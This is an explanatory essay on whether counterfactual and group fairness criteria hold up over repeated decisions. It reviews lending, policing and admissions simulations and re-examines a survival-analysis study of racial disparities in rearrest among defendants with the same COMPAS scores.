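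Suppose these are the same person in two worlds. A lender who approves the loan in both worlds is counterfactually fair and widens the gap by 67.5 points. A lender who refuses it in both is also counterfactually fair and, if refusals do not affect scores, does not change the gap. A lender who discriminates by approving only in the better world widens the gap by 30 points. By this measure, the discriminating lender does less harm than the fair lender who approves, although a credit score does not capture what the borrower did with the money.

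To put this into the recursion, let a loan be worth $b_0 + b_1S_t$, so that it is worth more to people with higher standing, and give everyone one unit of credit in every round. The gap then follows

$$G_{t+1} = (r + b_1)\,G_t + c$$

Feedback returns even though the decisions are identical. With $r = 0.9$, $b_1 = 0.12$ and $c = 1$, the factor is 1.02, and the gap compounds to 84.6 after 50 rounds. Real credit scores have a maximum, so the growth could not continue forever.

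### The delayed impact of fair lending

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this effect. Like nearly all research on repeated decisions, it tests group criteria, not counterfactual fairness. It considers demographic parity and equal opportunity, which requires equal loan approval rates across groups among people who would repay. Its account of how a decision changes the people it applies to can carry over to counterfactual fairness, because that account does not depend on which criterion the lender used.

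Liu and colleagues consider a bank that sets a score cutoff for each of two groups to maximise profit, with or without a fairness constraint. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them. The researchers ask whether the average score of the disadvantaged group rises or falls after one round of lending.

If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank is usually stricter, because it loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest otherwise. If a default costs it five times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at a repayment chance of five sixths. Applicants between two thirds and five sixths would benefit from loans that a profit-maximising bank refuses them. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend to these people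 raises their group's average score. If it also makes the bank lend to people below two thirds, those loans lower the average, and enough of them leave the group with a lower average score than it began with.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve, leave unchanged or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, depending on how scores are distributed. Decline is more likely when the group is small, because the bank then finds it cheaper to meet demographic parity by lending to the minority at close to the majority's rate than by turning away majority customers. Equal opportunity can also cause too much lending, but in some cases it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Unconstrained profit maximisation never lowers the group's average score, provided the bank is stricter than the borrower's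 own interest requires.

If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness constraints are less likely to do harm, because they counteract a mistake that kept loans from people who could have repaid them. The researchers' experiments on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

This model corresponds to $c = 0$ in the recursion. Two borrowers with the same score have the same chance of repaying and gain or lose the same amount, whichever group they belong to, so the only inequality is in the starting scores. Liu and colleagues justify this choice by saying that it spares them from modelling what the protected attribute causes. They also model only one round, and note that over longer periods background economic conditions might matter more than the bank's selection. The recursion would represent those conditions through $c$.

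### From one round to many

In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) extended this lending problem to many rounds, using simulation because the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable. Srinivasan (2020), a member of the team, reports in the blog post *ML-fairness-gym* that a lender who satisfies equal opportunity in every round may still violate it over the whole period.

A gap can build up over two years even if a lender approves applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups each year. In the first year of an invented example, group 0 has 100 such applicants and group 1 has 300, and the lender approves half of each. In the second year, group 0 has 300 and group 1 has 100, and the lender approves 90 percent of each. Over both years, the lender approves 320 of the 400 applicants who would repay from group 0 but only 240 of the 400 from group 1.

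Counterfactual fairness avoids this problem as long as the person applies in the same rounds in both worlds. If the chance of a loan in each round is the same in both worlds, so is the expected number of loans. Applying in the same rounds is a demanding condition, because people who have been refused may stop applying.

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) studies many rounds of decisions with a recursion much like the one above. Each round, a group's average score halves, then rises by 5 times the share of its members who get a positive decision. The protected group has 100 people and the other group has 200, and the 50 highest scorers overall get positive decisions. By assumption, these 50 are exactly the people who will succeed, so the decisions are perfectly accurate. Even so, if the protected group starts slightly behind, its average falls towards 0 while the other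 group's approaches 2.5. If the decision-maker instead picks the same share of each group, both averages converge to 5/3.

If the averages start at 1.5 and 1.8, after one round the gap of 0.3 grows to about 0.41 under the accurate rule and shrinks to 0.15 under equal shares. This model also has no $c$, so the gap fades once the two groups receive decisions at the same rate.

Paaßen and colleagues say that the accurate rule satisfies every fairness notion except demographic parity, and they cite the original paper on counterfactual fairness among the standards it meets. That is a mistake if group membership lowers the group's average score. In their model, a person's score equals the group's average multiplied by a personal factor, which has the same distribution in both groups. Switching the group therefore changes the score and, for some people, the decision. A counterfactually fair rule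 would select on the personal factor alone, which means picking the top sixth of each group, and that rule closes the gap. Repeated fair decisions therefore close the gap completely in this model, but only because nothing outside the decisions keeps renewing the disadvantage.

Feedback can also change the records without changing the people in them. Police find more crime where they patrol, and the next day's patrols go where the records show crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of this feedback in Baltimore, with 20 runs in each of eight settings. The study compared PredPol, which forecasts crime by giving extra weight to recent incidents, with simpler methods that map past hot spots.

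PredPol had the smallest average difference between the police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that it was fairer in the short term but amplified bias faster. Whether it amplified bias faster depends on the measure. In five of the eight settings, the difference in police shares drifted fastest under a hot-spot method that used one month of records. In some settings the drift was towards more policing of White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier simulation of Oakland had found a drift towards more policing of minority areas.

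### Can a gap appear between identical groups?

In the lending models, one group starts behind. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same starting point and abilities. Each generation, a college admits 30 percent of the population, taking successful people first regardless of group. Someone who attends is successful in the next generation with probability 0.9. A successful person who is turned away stays successful with probability 0.4, and an unsuccessful person who is turned away stays unsuccessful.

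In this version, gaps between the groups disappear on average. Even if 70 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other are successful at the start, both settle at 27 percent. But chance keeps opening new gaps, which are large in small populations. With places for a tenth of the population and about ten people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations came close to the maximum possible. Nothing in this version depends on group membership, so switching a person's group would change nothing for them, and these gaps are therefore not counterfactual gaps.

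Pokharel and colleagues then added an "affinity advantage". People who miss out on college have a slightly better chance of success if they belong to the group with more successful members, for example because contacts help them find work. With an advantage of only 3 percentage points, the groups' success rates separate and stay separated. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives success rates of about 35 percent in the leading group and 20 percent in the trailing one. Which group leads is a matter of chance, but from then on group membership affects a person's chance of success, and the college's rule passes the advantage on because it rewards success.

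The paper also derives the advantage at which the trailing group vanishes from college altogether. With a share $\alpha$ of places and a probability $p$ of success after attending, it is

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}$$

which is 0.15 for $\alpha = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$. At that point 60 percent of the leading group are successful and none of the other. A richer simulation, with continuous abilities instead of two types, showed the same tendency: a small advantage was enough to give the leading group about 60 percent of the places.

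Pokharel and colleagues did not test counterfactual fairness, but their equations allow a rough comparison. In a setting this simple, a counterfactually fair college would have to admit equal shares of both groups. If it admitted 30 percent of each group, taking successful members first, the trailing group would settle at 27 percent and the leading group at $27 + 0.7 \times 3 = 29.1$ percent, because the 70 percent who are not admitted still get the affinity advantage. The gap would be about 2 points instead of 15. As in the one-equation model, fair decisions remove the feedback through admissions but leave the advantage from other sources.

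### Who keeps applying?

A lender can only be fair to people who apply. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending simulator in which the number of applications depends on past decisions. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with profiles based on an American income dataset in which men are richer. Borrowers' wealth rises when they repay a loan and stays the same when they default. Groups apply more often as they get richer and as more of their applications succeed. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error, first in training and then over 3,000 episodes of lending.

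| What the lender maximised | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.91 |

These results are averages over ten runs, for a lender that accounted for how applicants would respond. The first two wealth gaps are too close to tell apart, since the second varied between runs with a standard deviation of 332. Under the opportunity penalty, the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, so the penalty no longer affected its behaviour. But the men had started richer, and they filed four times as many applications as the women and received four times as many loans per person.

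Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equality requires a lender to target outcomes instead of decisions, but their full results only partly support this. Penalising the difference in wealth between the two groups worked reliably. Other outcome targets left large gaps: 3,082 when the lender was rewarded for the poorer group's wealth, and 1,956 when it was rewarded for the total wealth of both groups. Rewarding the lender for the lower of the two groups' approval rates among good applicants, a target based on decisions, reduced the gap to 208 on average, though results varied enormously between runs.

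The result most relevant to counterfactual fairness comes from a simpler learning program that ignored how applicants would respond. Under most objectives, it came to approve almost everyone, and its results matched those of a rule that always approves. Such a rule is counterfactually fair, but the wealth gap ended at around 3,150, far larger than under the best profit-seeking lender. Men's wealth grew about ten times as much as women's. Defaults cost borrowers nothing in this simulator, so extra loans can only add to wealth, and the men kept applying for more of them.

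So $k$ in the recursion has two parts. Counterfactual fairness removes the first, the lender's response to a person's standing. The second, the applicant's own response, remains if wealthier or more successful people apply more often. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues also model people who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers.

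All of these simulators could test counterfactual fairness directly if someone ran each simulated person twice, changing the person's group but keeping the same random draws, and compared the two histories. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* does part of this by using causal models to simulate the short- and long-term effects of interventions in lending.

### Can fairer lending pay for itself?

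*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the cost of fairness to a lender can disappear once borrowers' scores respond. A bank expects to break even on an applicant at its cutoff, so accepting a few people just below that point costs very little. If they repay, their scores rise and they come back as better customers. A bank that looks only at today's data counts the small cost but misses the later gain.

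They tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants, drawn from American credit scores for white and Black borrowers. The lender gave some weight, between 0 and 1, to reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and chose its cutoffs using the original data. They then updated the scores once and compared the policies again. A default lowered a score by 150 points, a refusal lowered it by 50, and a repayment raised it by one of three amounts.

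| Points gained by repaying | Lowest weight on fairness worth choosing | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

At weights below the one in the middle column, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants would have been about 655, while the cutoff for white applicants did not change.

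This fits with the results of Liu and colleagues. Some applicants whom a profit-maximising bank refuses would benefit from a loan, and the bank can benefit from lending to them if they return. But a gain for the lender does not prove a gain for borrowers. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could never rise and would fall after a default, and judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions. Putting more weight on fairness then improved the lender's accuracy, because more Black applicants borrowed and defaulted, after which the lender could easily and correctly refuse them.

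The study covers a single round of responses and uses separate cutoffs by race, which the law may forbid. Its main result is for a kind of fairness that never reduces any group's access to loans. When the researchers asked for equal refusal rates instead, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 and the lender lost good customers. In that case, the lender did best after the scores had responded if it put no weight on fairness. A counterfactually fair lender would be closer to this second case, since in simple settings counterfactual fairness implies equal approval rates.

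## What happened when defendants with the same risk score were followed over time?

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) compared how soon police rearrested Black and white defendants with similar risk scores from the same software. Among defendants rated low risk, they detected no racial difference over short follow-up periods but detected one over longer periods. Their substantial revision, published in October 2026, is more cautious about what this result means.

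### The Broward County records

The software was COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not one of the questions, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan said that leaving out everything correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

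*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, started the dispute over whether COMPAS is fair. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given rating was about equally reliable for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested. In effect, ProPublica was judging the score by equalised odds, and Northpointe by something close to calibration.

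Han and colleagues used the data ProPublica had collected for this investigation. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists obtained the scores of 11,757 people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They counted jail bookings for new offences as rearrests, but not traffic tickets or missed court dates. When they checked 400 random cases, they found matching errors in 3.75 percent.

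*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more serious error in one of ProPublica's files. The file was meant to cover people observed for at least two years. Of the people observed for less than two years, ProPublica correctly removed those with no rearrest but kept 998 because they had been rearrested. This raised the apparent two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive rates that made the story famous did not change, because they depend only on people with no rearrest.

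Han and colleagues analysed 8,690 Black and white defendants, more than the 7,214 people of all races in the faulty file, so they cannot have relied on that file alone. Their method is also designed to handle data on people whose observation ends early.

### Measuring the time to a rearrest

A study that records only whether police rearrested someone within two years treats a rearrest in the first week the same as one in the 23rd month. It also has no simple way to include someone observed for only 18 months. Time-to-event data solve both problems because they include how long each person went without a rearrest and why observation ended.

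If observation ends for any reason other than a rearrest, the person's time is censored, meaning they went at least that long without a rearrest, but nobody knows how much longer they would have gone. Some Broward defendants are censored because the records stop in April 2016. Han and colleagues also censored people who returned to custody for something other than a crime, such as missing a probation meeting.

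Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the standard methods for such data, which come from medicine. A survival curve shows the probability $S(t)$ of reaching time $t$ without the event. To estimate it, the researcher multiplies together the chances of getting past each event. Suppose a study follows ten defendants. Police rearrest one on day 100, another returns to custody on day 150 for missing a meeting, and police rearrest a third on day 200. Nine of the ten get past day 100. Eight are still under observation just before day 200, and seven of them get past it, so

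$$S(200) = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{7}{8} \approx 0.79$$

The person who missed the meeting counts for as long as the study could observe them and then drops out of the calculation. This works only if the people the study could no longer observe would have faced the same risk as those who remained.

The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given time among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 2 between two groups means that one group's hazard is twice the other's at any given time.

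The log-rank test asks whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose 100 white and 50 Black defendants are still under observation on a day when police rearrest three of them. If race made no difference, the expected numbers would be two white defendants and one Black defendant. The test adds up these expected numbers over every day with a rearrest and compares the total for one group, $E$, with the number of rearrests that actually happened in that group, $O$:

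$$\chi^2 = \frac{(O - E)^2}{\text{Var}(O - E)}$$

A logrank statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Bland and Altman, in *The logrank test*, recommend comparing whole curves with this test because comparing the groups at a single date ignores what happened on other dates.

### What unequal curves can prove

To interpret a difference between the curves, Han and colleagues drew a causal diagram with five variables: race ($A$), context ($C$), score band ($M$), time to rearrest ($T$) and time to a return to custody. Context covers everything else that bears on a person's chances, such as work, housing and neighbourhood, and may be associated with race. The score band affects both times because officials act on it, and context may also affect both directly. The diagram has no direct arrow from race to either time, so any connection between race and rearrest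 must run through the score band or context.

The score band is a proxy for the justice system's decision about a defendant. It is approximate because judges see the score but do not have to follow it, so two defendants in the low band may have received different bail terms.

The fairness criterion in the revised paper is interventional racial parity. It holds if, for every time $t$ and every band $m$,

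$$P^{do(A=a)}[T > t \mid M = m] = P^{do(A=a')}[T > t \mid M = m]$$

The left side is the share of people in band $m$ who would reach time $t$ without a rearrest if an intervention set everyone's race to $a$, and the right side is the same share with race set to $a'$. Nobody can carry out these interventions. The study's main theorem gives a condition under which ordinary records are enough. If context has no direct effect on either time, then

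$$P^{do(A=a)}[T > t \mid M = m] = P[T > t \mid A = a, M = m] = P[T > t \mid M = m]$$

If context has no direct effect, the score band is the only link between race and rearrest. Black and white defendants in the same band must therefore have the same survival curve for time to rearrest. If their curves differ, context does have a direct effect, and the score band has missed something related to both race and rearrest.

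A difference between the curves does not prove that parity fails. Suppose that 30 percent of Black and 10 percent of white defendants in the low band live in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police rearrest 40 percent of the people who live there and 15 percent of those who live elsewhere, whatever their race. The rearrest rates are then 22.5 percent for Black defendants and 17.5 percent for white defendants. Suppose also that race has no effect on anyone's score or address, and is only correlated with address for historical reasons. Setting everyone's race to Black or to white would then not change where anyone lives. If the groups are equally large, the rearrest rate would be 20 percent in both cases, so parity would hold. It would fail if race itself determined where people lived.

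Han and colleagues measured a difference between groups with similar scores, not a counterfactual gap, which would compare the same person's outcomes in two worlds.

### Testing every follow-up period at once

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether there was a difference and when it became detectable, so they ran the log-rank test repeatedly, first on the early part of the follow-up and then on longer and longer stretches. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests on overlapping periods are not independent, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The first version of the study did not correct for it.

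The revised version uses a permutation test. Within a score band, a computer randomly reassigns the labels "Black" and "white" and leaves everyone's times unchanged. It then calculates the test statistic for every follow-up period and keeps the largest. Thousands of these shuffles show how large the maximum tends to be when race is irrelevant. The real maximum is significant at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of the shuffled maximums reach it. Because the shuffled maximums are also taken over every period, examining more periods doesn't raise the chance of a false positive.

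The difference becomes detectable in the first follow-up period when the real statistic exceeds the same threshold, the level that only 5 percent of the shuffled maximums reach.

Shuffling the race labels within a band is valid because the hypothesis under test is that context affects neither time directly. If so, race is unrelated to both times within a band, and every arrangement of the labels is equally likely.

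### The results

Police rearrested 2,410 of the 8,690 defendants during the follow-up. In the low-risk band, they rearrested 409 of 2,362 white defendants (17.3 percent) and 492 of 2,179 Black defendants (22.6 percent). The difference is detectable from day 270. The two groups' survival curves, which show the share of defendants not yet rearrested, are at most 6.5 percentage points apart.

If both groups had been observed for equally long and rearrested at the same rate, about 469 of the 901 rearrests in the low band would have been of white defendants and 432 of Black defendants, but the actual numbers were 409 and 492. A rough calculation from these totals gives a log-rank statistic of about 16, far above the 5 percent significance threshold of 3.84, and a hazard ratio of about 1.3. Han and colleagues report an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.25, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.43.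 So at any given time, among low-risk defendants not yet rearrested, police were rearresting Black defendants at a rate about 25 percent higher than white defendants. A single ratio summarises the whole follow-up period, so it cannot show whether the disparity grew. The disparity may also have begun before day 270, since a difference can exist before there are enough rearrests to detect it.

In the medium and high bands, the test found no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.41$ and $p = 0.66$). The first version of the study cited such results as a sign that the scores "effectively capture recidivism patterns" in these bands, but the test could easily have missed a small disparity. ProPublica's 2016 analysis implies hazard ratios of about 1.11 in the medium band and 1.09 in the high band. Even with groups of equal size, a study needs roughly 3,450 rearrests to have an 80 percent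 chance of detecting a ratio of 1.1, and these two bands had 1,509 combined.

Han and colleagues checked whether the low-band result depended on how they had set up the analysis.

- **Finer scores.** The low band covers four different scores. If Black defendants in the band mostly scored 4 and white defendants mostly scored 1, their curves would differ even if the score were a perfect guide to risk. The gap persisted when the researchers compared people with identical scores. In the first version, which tested each score separately, only scores 3 and 4 showed a significant difference, possibly because the other groups were too small.
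- **Perturbed scores.** The result also survived small changes to the scores, so it does not depend on exactly where each defendant happened to fall.
- **Competing risks.** Someone back in custody for missing a meeting can't be rearrested on the street, and may have been heading for a rearrest anyway. Treating such people as censored could therefore distort the curves. The alternative is to estimate what *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as cumulative incidence, which here is the probability of a rearrest by a given date with no earlier return to custody. The disparity remained.

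ProPublica had already found this disparity in 2016, when it fitted a survival model to nearly the same people and estimated a hazard ratio of about 1.32 between Black and white defendants in the low band. In its two-year tables, as corrected by Barenstein, about 27 percent of Black and 22 percent of white defendants with low scores were rearrested within two years. Han and colleagues added a causal interpretation of the disparity and an estimate of how much follow-up it takes to detect it.

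### How the second version differs from the first

| | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the criterion | Counterfactual racial parity | Interventional racial parity |
| Correction for repeated testing | None | Permutation test over all follow-up periods |
| When the low-band difference is detectable | After about seven months | After about nine months |
| Suggested role of outside factors | They may "accumulate and exacerbate" risk | They may "shape recidivism over time" |

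The new name is more accurate because the criterion compares everyone who would be in the low band under one intervention with everyone who would be there under the other, and these may be different people. Suppose heavier policing gives Black defendants longer arrest records, which add a point to their scores. Someone who scores 5 as a Black defendant would then score 4 as a white one, and would be in the low band only in the second case. A counterfactual criterion would compare the same person under both interventions, as Kusner and colleagues' definition does.

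The first version concluded that counterfactual fairness "may hold in the short term but falters over longer periods", and attributed this to "cumulative and compounding societal inequalities". This sentence is the source of the idea that the criterion works in the short term and fails in the long term, but the study showed neither. It did not test whether COMPAS scores are counterfactually fair, which would require a model of how race affects a person's answers and criminal record. It also did not track anything that could show whether one disadvantage was producing another. An abstract of *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* listed for a 2025 workshop makes the milder claim that outside factors may "accumulate and exacerbate recidivism risks over time". The revised abstract drops the words "accumulate" and "exacerbate".

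### What might explain the difference?

Both versions suggest that Black defendants may face worse housing, fewer jobs and less social support after arrest, but the data include no measure of these. In the first version, Han and colleagues acknowledged that they could not verify this explanation and hoped that others would collect the records needed to test it. Studies of re-entry support offer more direct evidence on whether help with housing or work prevents rearrest.

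COMPAS already accounts for some of these circumstances. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job, and the assessment also covers how stable a person's housing is. So if work and housing explain the difference, either the questionnaire missed something about them or people's circumstances diverged after they answered it. A defendant who has a job on the day of the assessment may lose it a month later because of the arrest.

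The score may also have missed differences between the defendants. It ranks people only moderately well. When ProPublica compared random pairs of defendants, the one in the higher risk category was rearrested sooner about 64 percent of the time. With a score this imprecise, two groups in the same band can easily differ in average risk from the first day.

Policing is another possible explanation, because the records show arrests, not offences. Barenstein points out that the measured rate depends on how much policing there is and how aggressive it is. If low-risk Black and white defendants committed offences at the same rate, but each offence by a Black defendant was 25 percent more likely to lead to an arrest, the hazard ratio would still be 1.25. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that a mismatch between what researchers want to measure and what they observe is especially harmful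 when it differs between groups. It also reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods, since conclusions drawn without proper context can mislead the public debate on criminal justice.

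## Did that disparity grow, or did it only become detectable?

In the first version of their study, Han and colleagues found no significant racial difference among low-risk defendants over the first seven months, but a significant one over longer periods. They concluded that outside factors had "limited or no influence" on racial differences in the early months. But there were few early rearrests, so the test could have missed a difference that existed.

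Suppose police rearrest one group at a higher rate than the other, and the ratio between the rates stays constant. Early on, the difference may be too small to tell from chance. As rearrests accumulate, the groups' totals move apart and a statistical test eventually detects the difference, even though the defendants' circumstances haven't changed. The disparity is getting worse only if the difference in rates itself increases over time.

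### A constant difference, detected late

Suppose that there is no censoring and that police rearrest low-risk Black defendants at 1.25 times the rate of low-risk white defendants. If each group's hazard $h$ is constant, the share rearrested by month $t$ is $1 - e^{-ht}$. If police have rearrested 20 percent of the white group by month 24, the monthly hazard is 0.93 percent for white defendants and 1.16 percent for Black defendants.

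With groups as large as those in the study (2,362 white and 2,179 Black defendants), the log-rank test should give roughly

$$z \approx \ln(1.25)\,\sqrt{D\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where $D$ is the number of rearrests so far and $p$ is the white share of the defendants, 0.52. This $z$ is the square root of the log-rank statistic described earlier, so the usual threshold of 3.84 becomes 1.96. After Han and colleagues corrected for testing every follow-up period, their threshold for the low-risk band was a p-value of about 0.0047, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.83.

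| Follow-up | White rearrested | Black rearrested | Gap (points) | Total rearrests | Expected $z$ | Chance that $z$ exceeds 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8% | 3.4% | 0.7 | 140 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 9 months | 8.0% | 9.9% | 1.9 | 406 | 2.2 | 28% |
| 24 months | 20.0% | 24.3% | 4.3 | 1,003 | 3.5 | 76% |

A researcher would probably find no disparity among these defendants at three months and a clear one at two years. The gap in the totals would have grown sixfold, but the ratio between the two rates would have stayed at 1.25. A disparity can therefore become detectable late without compounding.

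Even exactly equal rates at three months would not rule out the hazard ratio of 1.25 that the study later reported. With 140 rearrests, the 95 percent confidence interval around a hazard ratio of 1 runs from about 0.72 to 1.39.

In the illustration, the expected $z$ does not reach 2.83 until about month 15. In the real data, $z$ reached 2.83 at month nine, perhaps by chance or because more of the rearrests came early. That early rise makes it unlikely that the disparity began late. If the two groups had been rearrested at equal rates for the first seven months, the Black rate would typically have had to be about two and a half times the white rate over the next two months for $z$ to reach 2.83 by month nine. That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 1.25 over the whole follow-up.

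The revised study nearly accepts this. It calls day 270 the "detectability onset" and says that analyses covering less time "lack the power to surface disparities".

### What growth would look like

The clearest evidence of growth would be a hazard ratio that rises over time. A researcher could estimate one ratio for the first nine months and another for the next fifteen, counting only people not yet rearrested at the start of each period. Han and colleagues report only one ratio for the whole follow-up.

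Their data could reveal only a large change. With the rearrests in the illustration, comparing the two windows has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change if the later ratio is about 1.4 times the earlier one, such as a rise from 1.05 to 1.5. The comparison would usually miss a rise from 1.15 to 1.35.

The hazard ratio can also fall if nobody's treatment improves. Police tend to rearrest the highest-risk people first, so the group they rearrest faster loses its high-risk members sooner. Suppose half of each group is high risk and half is low risk, with monthly hazards of 5 and 1 percent for white defendants and 6.25 and 1.25 percent for Black defendants. Among people not yet rearrested, the ratio between the groups falls from 1.25 at the start to 1.14 by month 24, although every Black defendant still faces a rate 25 percent above that of a white defendant at the same risk level. The ratio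 could therefore stay flat while the disparity gets worse.

A rising ratio would still not establish compounding, in which an existing gap itself produces a larger one. The ratio could also rise because police stepped up patrols in Black neighbourhoods in the second year, for example. To show compounding, a researcher would have to trace how an early setback, such as losing a job, led to later ones.

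### Longer follow-ups

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has followed released prisoners for much longer than the Broward records allow. Antenangeli and Durose (2021), in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008*, report that 82 percent were arrested at least once within ten years. The share arrested each year declined over time from 43 percent in the first year. The Bureau also followed a cohort representing 401,288 prisoners released in 30 states in 2005, of whom about 40 percent were Black and 40 percent white.

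When arrests are this common, the gap between two groups' totals is a poor guide to whether a disparity is growing. If the hazard ratio stays at 1.25, the gap widens until 59 percent of the white group and 67 percent of the Black group have been arrested. The gap then shrinks because the Black group has fewer people left to arrest for the first time. When the white figure reaches 80 percent, the Black figure is 87 percent, and the gap has fallen from 8.2 points to 6.6.

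A better measure is the chance of a first arrest in each year among people with no earlier arrest since release. If $F_t$ is the share arrested by the end of year $t$, this chance is

$$\frac{F_t - F_{t-1}}{1 - F_{t-1}}$$

For example, suppose the cumulative share arrested rises in one year from 70 to 76 percent among Black people and from 60 to 68 percent among white people. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but in both groups 20 percent of those not yet arrested are arrested that year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' online tool, announced in *Introducing the Recidivism Patterns Explorer* (2026), graphs recidivism rates for groups of released prisoners by demographic characteristics and is a starting point for such calculations.

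These cohorts cannot settle the question about Broward. They could show whether racial differences in arrest rates change over ten years, but not whether arrest rates diverge between Black and white people with equal risk scores. The prisoners have no common risk score, so a gap between Black and white prisoners could reflect differences in risk on the day of release as well as what happened afterwards. They had also served time in state prisons, whereas the Broward defendants had only recently been arrested.

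### What does rejecting the null hypothesis establish?

The null hypothesis, that context has no direct effect, was unlikely from the start, because context includes everything relevant that the score band leaves out. A single band can contain a 22-year-old with no record and a 50-year-old with several old convictions. If age or record still affects the chance of rearrest within the band, the band has left something out, even if housing and employment make no difference. The test detects this omission only if it makes the survival curves of Black and white defendants differ.

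The causal diagram also assumes that race has no direct effect on rearrest. But police officers can see a person's race, and if they are quicker to stop and arrest Black people, the survival curves will differ even when context has no effect. The test will then wrongly attribute the difference to context. Han and colleagues list unequal enforcement after release among the possible contextual factors. That covers heavier patrols in some neighbourhoods, but an officer's reaction to a person's race would need a direct arrow from race to rearrest.

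The revised study has answers to several narrower objections.

- **Unequal scores within the band.** The comparison of people with identical scores gave a p-value of 0.033 once the researchers had pooled the results. The disparity was still significant, but the evidence was much weaker than in the main test, where the p-value was 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 random shuffles can give.
- **Differences in age or charge.** The adjusted hazard ratio of 1.25 comes from a Cox model, a regression for time-to-event data, which took account of further demographic and charge characteristics. It is close to the unadjusted figure of about 1.3, so these characteristics seem to explain little of the gap.
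- **Returns to custody.** The researchers found no significant racial difference in returns to custody in any band, so these are unlikely to have distorted the comparison of rearrests.
- **Errors in the scores.** The researchers moved a random 10 percent of Black defendants from the low band to the medium band, and a random 10 percent of white defendants the other way. They did this 100 times, and the difference remained significant every time, with a largest p-value of 0.013.

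The last check covers only random errors, which barely change the average risk of the Black defendants who remain in the low band. If COMPAS had instead underrated a tenth of them whom police rearrested at a rate of 40 percent, the same as Black defendants in the high band, removing that tenth would lower the rearrest rate among Black defendants in the low band from 22.6 to 20.7 percent. This would close more than a third of the gap with white defendants.

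Together, these checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the low-band disparity. They do not identify its cause, and adjusting for recorded characteristics cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

### Why equal scores do not make people comparable

Han and colleagues motivate their criterion by imagining two people who are identical except for perceived race. Two real defendants with the same score may differ in many other ways, and race may have helped produce those differences.

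Kusner and colleagues explain the problem in a supplement to their 2017 paper, using the equation $X = A + U$. If two people both have $X = 4$, the one with $A = 1$ must have $U = 3$ and the one with $A = 0$ must have $U = 4$. Matching them on $X$ therefore guarantees that their background factors differ. A prediction equal to $U$ is counterfactually fair, but it gives these two people different values.

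To apply this to risk scores, let $X$ be the score and $U$ the part of it that reflects a person's own conduct. Let $A = 1$ for Black defendants, and suppose again that heavier policing adds one point to their scores. The table compares two invented rules for the chance of rearrest, in percent.

| Chance of rearrest | Black defendant with score 4 | White defendant with score 4 | The same Black defendant, had they been white |
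|---|---|---|---|
| $5U$ | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| $5U + 5A$ | 20 | 20 | 15 |

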